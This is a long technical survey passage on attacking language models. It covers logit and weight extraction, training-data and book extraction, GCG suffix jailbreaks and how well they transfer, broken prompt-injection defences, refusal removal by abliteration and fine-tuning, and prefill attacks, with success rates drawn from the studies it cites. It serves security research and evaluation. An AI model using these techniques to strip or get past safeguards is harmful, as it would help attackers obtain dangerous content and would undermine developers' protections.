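Their own method distorts the logits with a smooth function, then adds noise that depends on the prompt and a secret key, so repeating a query returns the same noise. It withstood all the attacks they tried. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when each query gets fresh noise, averaging $M$ repeats can cut the squared error by at most a factor of $M$. The proof covers one input at a time, as the paper notes, and does not limit an attacker who trains a copy on noisy scores for many different inputs.

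### What newer theory adds

The 2024 attacks reach only the last layer. Two 2025 papers by Golowich and co-workers, summarised in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), extended the rank idea to the whole model. The first found that the log-probabilities of real language models form a matrix of approximately low rank. The second proved that an algorithm can learn any model with this property in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The algorithm needs full probability vectors, which production APIs don't return, and polynomial time can still be too long to be practical. The theorem shows that, in principle, keeping the weights secret would not protect a model whose API returned those full vectors.

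Nie and colleagues ask how much stays hidden when an API shows only the $K$ most likely tokens. Assume first that it shows their raw logits. Each hidden token's logit can then be anything up to the lowest visible one, $\tau$. The hidden tokens might have almost no probability between them, or as much as

$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

where $Z_A$ is the sum of $e^{z}$ over the visible tokens. The theorem states that $U_K$ is exactly the largest total-variation distance between two distributions that fit the same observation. (This distance is the most that two distributions can disagree about the probability of any set of tokens.)

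In the Canberra example from the first section, an API that showed only the logits 4 and 2 would leave an uncertainty of 19%. If the API showed log-probabilities instead, the caller would see that "Canberra" and "Sydney" together have a probability of about 94%, so the uncertainty would be just under 6%.

The difference is larger on a real model. For a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on mathematics, with 20 visible tokens, $U_K$ averaged 0.908, but the probability of the hidden tokens averaged only 0.176. Commercial APIs have normally returned log-probabilities, so the 0.176 figure applies to them, and a top-20 limit hides much less than 0.908 suggests. The theorem also assumes a single observation for each position in the text. A caller who can set logit bias can make many observations per position, which is how the 2024 attacks got around a top-five limit. Hiding the scores also doesn't protect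 a model's skills. In the same experiments, training on the teacher's written solutions recovered 96% of its added mathematical ability, while training on top-$K$ scores for the same problems recovered 12%.

Even exact log-probabilities determine a prompt's logits only up to a constant shared by all of them. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that floating-point rounding can reveal that constant to a caller who sees only the chosen token.

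Computers store logits with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Two tokens with logits 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as they would with logits 29.875 and 27.875, but rounding can make the two cases differ after 2 is added to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second's. In the first case, both results are at 32, where the gap is wide enough that the extra 0.0000014 is lost in rounding and the tokens tie. In the second case, both are just below 32, where the gap is half as wide, so the second token still scores higher after rounding.

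By choosing biases that exploit this effect, Chen and Gong recover the original logits of two tokens exactly in at most 52 queries. The proof assumes that:

- the server adds each bias in a single rounded operation with 32-bit numbers
- it always picks the highest score and breaks ties in a fixed order
- the logits stay the same from query to query
- the attacker knows roughly what range they lie in

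The last two assumptions matter in practice. When Chen and Gong tested 704 inputs on 11 open models with one preset range for each model, they recovered 504 exactly, got 103 wrong, and got no answer for the rest. Searching many ranges, using stored logits, raised the correct answers to 632 and gave no wrong ones. On three widely used server programs, running on servers the researchers controlled, recovery worked for all 128 test inputs per program and took about 120 calls each. But when they changed the number of requests processed together, the logits of two small models shifted slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs differed. A busy commercial service might change this number constantly, but they did not test one.

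They also extracted a complete last layer from a toy model with 260,000 parameters. This took between 1.4 and 2.7 million token choices for a layer of 512 by 64, or about 27 per logit. At that rate, the layer of 819 million parameters would need more than 20 billion. Nearly all of these token choices go to the older step of measuring the differences between logits, and the new leak accounts for only 1.8% of them.

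Chen and Gong propose a fix that takes little computation. They say a server should subtract the largest logit from all the others before it adds the bias. Many programs already do this subtraction to avoid overflow, but doing it after adding the bias is too late. In their test, subtracting first removed all 2,578 differences that an attacker could have exploited and changed none of 9,216 ordinary choices made with random biases. It changed 369 of 3,168 choices that they had deliberately placed near a tie.

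### Recovering training data

Attacks on training data can harm people other than the model's owner, and some of them need much less access.

Someone who has the weights can calculate how likely the model is to produce any passage, without generating it. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, the model will produce the passage 61% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 200 tries, and at 50%, about once in $10^{15}$.

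In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to whole books. They took overlapping pieces of each book and computed the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would continue with exactly the next 50. With Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The harm from this memorization falls on authors and publishers. Because the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the test.

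The usual attack using **log-probabilities** is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Its simplest form checks whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. OpenAI's API once returned log-probabilities for the tokens in a prompt, so one call could score a whole passage. It now returns them only for generated tokens, so a caller has to check a passage one token at a time, and the true next token might not be among the 20 shown.

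Membership inference works poorly on pretraining data, even with better access. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested five such attacks on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data is public. In most settings, the attacks barely beat random guessing. This is partly because the models see a huge number of texts, each about once, and partly because texts inside and outside the training data often overlap. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained on their medical record or novel will rarely get an answer this way.

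Liu and colleagues show that an attacker may be able to extract training data even when membership tests are weak. Membership inference depends on how much training on a passage raised its probability, whereas extraction depends on how high that probability is now. Suppose adding a passage from a famous speech to the training data raised its probability from 40% to 50%. The change is a poor sign of membership, but the model repeats the passage about half the time. Now suppose the probability of a private email rose from one in a trillion to one in a billion. That thousandfold rise is a strong sign of membership, but an attacker would need about a billion tries to extract the email.

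The same problem affects differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can influence the model. A number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the limit. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a bound that Liu and colleagues quote keeps a passage's probability below three in a million if its prior probability was one in a million, but allows it to reach 73% if the prior was one half.

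Liu and colleagues propose measuring how many queries an attacker needs to extract a protected passage. A model meets their standard at level $b$ if extracting any protected passage of a given length takes at least $2^b$ queries on average. They estimate this from the rank of each correct token. The token ranked $k$th can't have a probability above $1/k$, whatever sampling settings the caller picks. If a passage has ten tokens ranked second and the rest ranked first, its probability is therefore at most $1/2^{10}$, and extracting it from that prompt takes at least 1,024 tries on average. A provider can run this check on its own model before release, but outsiders need the weights or extensive log-probability access.

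**Text output alone** is enough to extract some training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce raw text. For about $200 in queries, they obtained more than 10,000 distinct passages copied word for word from its training data, which they confirmed by comparing the output with several terabytes of text collected from the web.

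The check could confirm only passages that were already in a public collection, so the count leaves out any private text the model may have memorised. The attacker can't choose what comes out, so the attack is a poor way to look for one person's details. The people exposed are those whose contact details or writing happened to be in the training data, including anyone who later had the original page taken down.

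In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried a more targeted attack, extracting a book, on four commercial models through ordinary text access. They first tested whether a model would continue a short passage from the book. If it did, they repeatedly prompted it to keep going. They scored each attempt by the share of the book that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* varied widely.

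| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table is not a fair ranking, but it shows that a closed model can contain most of a book and that a customer with only text access can extract it. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, which suggests that refusals can stop this kind of extraction, at least when the request is recognisable. All four models have since been superseded, and the figures may not hold for their successors. The experiment is more useful to rights holders, who can use it as evidence that a company trained on their books, than to readers, who have easier ways to get the novel.

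## Attacks computed with gradients, and their transfer to closed models

An attacker searching for a jailbreak needs to know whether one failed attempt came closer to working than another, but a chat window shows only a refusal for both. With the weights, the attacker can compute how probable a compliant answer was and use gradients to estimate which changes of wording would make it more probable. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Providers of closed models don't give out gradients, so GCG threatens those models only if the prompts it finds on open models transfer to them.

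### The objective and the search

GCG leaves the harmful request $x$ as it is and adds a short string of tokens after it, the suffix $s$. It looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with a chosen sentence $y$ that agrees to help:

$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\,(y_i \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. Suppose it has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 10%. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is then 23, and the model would write the sentence once in ten billion tries. If a suffix raises each probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 1 and the sentence appears 35% of the time. The objective covers only the opening because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to answer, which is also why prefilling works.

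A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to try. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list single-token replacements that look promising, tests a random selection of them on the model, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The tests are necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 tests each, or 256,000 evaluations of the model for one suffix. An attacker with a private copy of the model needs only computing time to do this.

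"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" adds up the loss over 25 requests to get a suffix that works on many requests, and also over several models to get one that transfers. Two suffixes were each computed on a single small open-weight model and tested on new requests to that same model. The suffix for Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of them, and the suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%.

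### How much the gradient contributes

The gradient itself may contribute little to these results. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) compared two searches that differed only in whether they used the gradient or random choice to pick which replacements to test. Both were run on 50 examples of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that someone else's AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. Averaged over several starting points, the two searches did about equally well.

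The random search still needed the loss, which an attacker could calculate from log-probabilities if an API returned them for the target sentence. So GCG may not need access to gradients, though this experiment used a single short target phrase and the result may not hold for every jailbreak.

Pandya and colleagues gained more from the weights with their own attack, which tries to concentrate the model's attention on the attacker's instructions. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The attack needs to read these values, which no API returns. With 25 added tokens, it succeeded in 57.5% of cases against a version of Llama 3 trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 32.5% for GCG.

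### The 2023 transfer figures

Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then used 388 harmful requests to test them on closed models. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request, asking for an agreeing first phrase | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
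| The better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The usually quoted figures, 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, come from the last row, so they allow the attacker four tries at each request. For PaLM 2, the researchers also drew eight answers per try and counted a success if any complied. Still, a single short suffix computed on other models raised the share of requests GPT-4 complied with from 8% to about a third. Claude 2 complied with almost none.

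One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed on GPT-3.5 after the gradient-based attack, and got nearly all of them through using only a chat window.

### Replications and newer models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment with 13 open models. They judged the answers with a classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues had matched strings of text, and they counted only the increase in the attack's success rate over sending the request alone. Suffixes computed on Vicuna and Guanaco brought no increase on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one of the Starling models. The developers had trained these three on comparisons between better and worse answers, as most large developers do. Suffixes did not reliably transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

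Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They were cautious about both results because OpenAI could have patched the models without telling anyone. Zou and colleagues had shared their findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so OpenAI had the opportunity to do this.

Part of the disagreement may come from luck in the search for suffixes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than a thousand suffixes for Gemma 2, each computed for a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of other harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Two papers can therefore reach very different conclusions about the same attack if one reports its best suffix and the other reports an average. An attacker can pick the best suffix on a private copy, but must query a closed model to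 find out which one works best there.

Transfer also failed in a more recent paper, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). The paper tested prompt injections on AI agents that handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. Injections computed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, the only closed model tested. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email.

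Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, an extension of PAIR that also uses a helper model and needs only the target's text replies. TAP succeeded about 5% of the time when run directly against GPT-5. On the open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though GCG had the gradients. TAP's helper was GPT-5, which is far more capable than Qwen3-4B, and the researchers found that weaker helpers did worse. But anyone can rent a capable helper to attack a closed model, whose gradients are unavailable.

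There seems to be no published test of gradient-computed jailbreaks on the closed models of late 2026 with their safeguard classifiers running. Such attacks would probably do badly, because GCG's suffixes usually look like nonsense, which makes them easy to flag, and a suffix computed on an open model has not been adjusted to get past the closed model's classifier. But this is an inference from older models and from agents, and an attacker could build a surrogate that includes a classifier.

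### When transfer should be expected

Attacks are much more likely to transfer when the target model is derived from the surrogate. Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open-weight model on their own data and keeping the result private. *One Leak Away*, published in December 2025, imitated this by fine-tuning each of eight open chat models, of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, mathematics and code. It then computed attacks on the public originals and tried them on the fine-tuned versions, which the simulated attacker could not query.

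| Attack | Access | Success, averaged over five fine-tuned versions of each model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on the fine-tuned model itself | Target's weights | 30% to 70% |
| GCG on the public original | Original's weights | 9% to 40% |
| The paper's own method | Original's weights | 63% to 89% |

GCG suffixes transferred better to fine-tuned models when they were computed on the model that had been fine-tuned rather than on unrelated models. For instance, suffixes computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna worked 40% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only 1.4% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B.

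The new method starts by fine-tuning several versions of the original model and recording which jailbreaks transfer to them. Simple classifiers can predict transfer from the original's internal activity, with about 75% accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the search then favours wording that the classifiers predict will transfer. The search again did not need gradients. On fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, random edits succeeded 66% to 78% of the time, compared with 52% to 65% for a gradient-based version of the same method. The method's success rate often exceeded 60% even on models fine-tuned from a different original, so a shared base helps but isn't essential among small open models.

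These results apply directly to a company whose product is a lightly fine-tuned Llama or Qwen. Its attackers need only find out or guess which model it started from. The results are much weaker evidence about Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 Astra, whose original weights are not public. The "pretrained" models in the experiment already refused harmful requests, and ordinary fine-tuning probably left much of that behaviour unchanged. If a company started from a model without safety training and used its own methods to train it to refuse, attacks might transfer less well.

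Two models can also be related through their training data. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggest this may be why their suffixes worked better on GPT models than on Claude. If so, a distilled copy of a closed model would make a better surrogate than an unrelated open model. The strength of the surrogate's safety training also matters. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes computed on Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen than suffixes computed on Qwen did to Llama.

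A more recent claim of transfer is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may refer to the 2023 experiment in which suffixes computed on Vicuna worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The claim appears in the description of *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode published by the security news site CyberScoop on 24 September 2026. The description mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models "that transferred straight to frontier systems". The guest was Matt Fredrikson, who helped develop GCG and runs the security company Gray Swan AI. The description gives no paper, date or model, but it closely matches the 2023 experiment. If so, the "frontier systems" were those of 2023, and the episode adds no evidence about the models of 2026.

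### Worst-case tests and realistic attackers

Critics say that gradient attacks are a poor model of real attackers, who have no gradients for closed models and have cheaper ways to attack them. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that reliable jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300, though Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues call gradient methods potentially "unrealistic in restricted deployment settings".

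Their results also show that DeepSeek's models resisted automated and gradient-based attacks fairly well but were more vulnerable to prompts written by people. A developer who tested such a model only with GCG would overestimate its safety.

Others argue that a defence should hold against the strongest attacker. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how the system works, because secrets leak and attackers improve. Pandya and colleagues concede that it is "often unrealistic" to assume the attacker has full knowledge, but they do so because it gives the hardest test.

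Weak tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that ordinary GCG never produced a working all-purpose suffix against one defended version of Llama 3. A stronger variant, which works through intermediate versions of the model saved during training, produced one that worked 75.3% of the time, so the 0% result for ordinary GCG was little evidence that the defence was strong. Normally only the developer has those intermediate versions, so the stronger variant is a tool for auditors rather than a likely attack.

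In the broadest worst-case test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke all twelve published defences they tried, most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and ten to stop prompt injection. The researchers attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work.

| Method | Defences attacked | Feedback the attacker used | Result |
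|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1 | Loss and gradients from the weights | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write attacks | 4 | Replies and scores based on log-probabilities | 98% on the defence that gradients also attacked, 100% on two others, over 80% on the fourth |
| Search, in which a model rewrites earlier attempts | 8 | Replies, actions and any detector's confidence score | About 90% or more on six, 71% and 76% on the others |
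| People | The same 8 as search | The agent's reasoning and actions | At least one success in every scenario |

The comparison that gave 96% and 98% covers only one defence, so it doesn't show that gradient methods are generally as good as reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient methods as "still unreliable" and recommend attacks that work directly on text.

In the human test, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the search method also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

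A defence that "fails" by this standard may still stop nearly every attempt. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request to see whether it still takes the same actions. In the competition, at most 2.4% of submissions got past MELON on any model. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions that can be saved and shared needs only one success, but it is harder to succeed repeatedly from accounts that the provider can close.

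The search's success rate also depended on the underlying model. Without any added defence, it was 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5 Mini. With Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust, the rates were 99% and 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

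The tests also assumed generous access in other ways. The search used each detector's confidence score to identify blocked attempts that had come close, but a commercial service can return a refusal without a score. Reinforcement learning relied on log-probabilities, which many newer APIs withhold. For closed models, the realism of these tests therefore depends less on gradients than on how much an attacker can learn from each failure. The human competitors had neither scores nor log-probabilities, and nobody told them which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

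## Experiments on models with downloadable weights

An attacker who can download the deployed model doesn't need attacks that transfer from another model, and seldom needs a search like GCG. It takes less work to change the model once so that it stops refusing, or to write the first words of each answer for it.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Developers mostly wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse, when it has already learned most of what it knows. Refusing keeps knowledge out of the model's answers but doesn't erase it, so an attacker only has to change how the model responds.

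Fine-tuning reduces a model's refusals by training it a little more on examples of compliant answers. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, cites a 2023 experiment on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. Less than $200 of training on a single graphics card cut the model's refusals to about 1%.

Refusal removal, often called abliteration, edits the weights directly. In 2024, Arditi and co-workers compared the internal activity of 13 chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and found that the average difference pointed in one direction. Adding that direction to the activity made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. The edit stops the layers from writing anything in that direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that it needs only a few hundred contrasting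 prompts and a single GPU.

A single direction may not account for all of a model's refusals. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) found refusal spread widely across layers, especially in the largest models. Standard methods still removed Kimi K2's refusals on cybersecurity, although that model has a trillion parameters.

Prefilling leaves the weights as they are. A model picks each token according to the request and everything already in the answer. If $x$ is the request and the attacker has written the first $k$ tokens $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k$, the model draws the next one from

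$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k)$$

exactly as if it had chosen the opening itself. Safety training mainly makes a refusal likely at the start of an answer, and the attacker has skipped the start. GCG only makes an agreeing opening more likely, while prefilling makes it certain and costs nothing.

### Whether newer models resist refusal removal

The developer of one removal method reported that the older techniques increasingly fail on the latest models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release: two from Qwen and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. Every method got 100 search trials per model, with the same limit on how much the edit could change the probabilities of the first token. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search.

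Whether the newer release refused more than the older one depended on the pair of models. After edits that remove directions, the newer release refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. After the newer method, which optimises the weights without looking for a direction, it refused between 26 points less and 34 points more. The figures for this method come from one run per model. Hadetskyi and colleagues edited 24 open models and found that the type of safety training and the architecture were the best predictors of the effect.

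A limit of 100 trials suits a fair comparison, but attackers can run more. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes a team that ran 10,000 trials to stop its own models from refusing soldiers' questions. A model whose refusal rate is still 37 points higher after 100 trials may have a much smaller advantage after 10,000.

### What refusal removal costs the model

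Removing refusals can damage other abilities, by widely varying amounts. The military team's model lost 1% to 4% on its tasks while reaching answer rates comparable to those of the best general-purpose models. A publicly available version of Google's Gemma 3 12B with refusals removed did much worse. It had still passed the usual quick checks, since it refused only 7 of 100 test prompts and its first-token probabilities had barely changed.

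*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) compared a stripped Llama 3.3 70B with the original on harmless chemistry. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared stripped versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, downloaded from third parties, with the originals on two sets of hacking tasks.

| Model | Test | Original | Stripped version |
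|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | General tasks | – | 12.3% lower on average |
| Gemma 3 12B | GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | – | 27.8% lower |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 chemistry tasks, average score | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Exploiting web applications, 78 tasks | – | 3 fewer tasks solved |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Reproducing software flaws, 120 tasks | – | 2 more tasks solved |
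| GLM-5.3-Flash | Exploiting web applications, 78 tasks | – | Same number solved |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Reproducing software flaws, 120 tasks | 22 solved | 36 solved |

The chemistry gap is about as large as its uncertainty, and the DeepSeek differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM's gain of 14 tasks is statistically significant, but Zabihi and Pelaseyed couldn't trace it to refusals. Two automated reviews of excerpts from the original models' runs found no refusals, although the excerpts left out much of the text. Whoever made the stripped GLM may also have changed something else. When a different provider ran other copies of the models on the same 120 tasks, the original GLM did better than the stripped one.

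Removing a model's refusals can also change its behavior on tasks the original never refuses. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two families of models a decision task on which the originals did not refuse once in 10,800 decisions. The same method was used to remove refusals from both families. The modified models made more optimistic choices in both, but expressed more confidence in one family and less in the other.

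### Tests of prefilling

In early 2026, FAR.AI published the largest study of prefilling, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026). It tested 23 strategies for opening an answer on 50 open-weight models. A Gemma model stripped of its safeguards wrote most of the openings. Each strategy had five versions for each of 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the attacker had 115 tries per request. An attack counted as successful only if two automatic judges both found the answer strongly helpful.

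With every strategy available, nearly all the recent large models complied with close to 100% of the requests, and the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, complied with 75%. As a baseline, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without any prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests, so repetition alone achieved most of the effect on that model. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more often without a prefill, so the prefill made a larger difference for them.

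Some openings worked much better than others. Averaged over six recent models, a generic agreeing phrase worked on 19.6% of requests, one that named the topic worked on 47.1%, and the best strategy worked on 73.7%. Larger models were generally no harder to attack than smaller ones from the same family.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. When the attacker prefilled the reasoning, most of them produced the harmful content in the reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is right for downloaded weights because whoever runs the model can read all of its output. On a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the attacker would see only the refusal.

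OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B was more resistant, and all the strategies together got only 25% of harmful requests through its reasoning stage. Skipping that stage raised success to at least 99% but made the model less capable. With almost all strategies, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10 to 54 points from 96.2%. A prefill tailored to the model succeeded on 92.2% of harmful requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

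Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with refusal removal. With refusals removed, three of the models complied with 78% to 98% of the requests, roughly as many as the original models did under the full set of prefills. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled GPT-OSS above the version with refusals removed in 87% of cases, but rated the two Qwen models higher with refusals removed in 86% and 92%.

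In May 2026, FAR.AI tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The model refused every harmful request that the researchers made directly. They then tried three attacks, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain they tested.

| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Attacker's working time | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
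| Jailbreak already public for DeepSeek-V3.2 | User message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| New prompt-based jailbreak | User message and the developer's standing instructions | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling | Both of these and the opening of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

None of the three attacks used the weights. The researchers ran them through DeepSeek's own API, so the test measures the safeguards of a hosted service and doesn't show what access to the weights would have added. The attack that needed the least access was also the quickest and worked every time. The public jailbreak had circulated on social media for use on the previous model and needed no changes. DeepSeek could block it on its own servers with a filter, but it can't patch the copies that people have downloaded. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual performance in biology, chemistry and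 coding.

The third test concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. With one short prefill, reused word for word, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. That figure is the maximum, not an average, but a prefill that works unchanged on nearly every request is a universal jailbreak, which anyone who runs the model can copy once one person has found it.

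These results don't apply to most closed models. Recent Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash don't accept prefills (see the first section). Kien Do, of the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a developer, with regret, that the company had "no plans to allow pre-fill". DeepSeek's API still accepted prefills when FAR.AI tested it. Even if DeepSeek and Moonshot removed the feature from their own services, people running the weights elsewhere would still have it.

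### Compliance and real help to an attacker

A compliant answer helps an attacker only if it is correct and goes beyond what they could have found without the model. FAR.AI's prefilling study didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and most of its requests were general questions that take little reasoning. FAR.AI expects most of the answers to be right, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

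Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of technology, tried to measure the help itself. Its director, Hadley, describes a pilot that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed. Each model got one question at a time, with no jailbreak and no second attempt.

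The models fully refused 57% of the prompts. For another 15%, they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. Two of the 27 models were stripped versions made by third parties, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The article gives no separate rates for the unmodified versions of those two, so it doesn't show how much of their compliance came from the stripping. Changing the stated purpose of the same request from causing harm to research, which anyone with a chat window can do, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

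To measure uplift, the organisation had an AI agent search the web for the same information and compared the results with the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the search found. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on. This is better evidence than a refusal rate. However, one such answer is enough for a model to be counted, and the figures don't separate the stripped models from the rest.

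Hacking ability is easier to measure, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hosted version of Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and with the strongest American models.

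| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on developing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that the model exploited to run code of its choice | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | Up to 7 |

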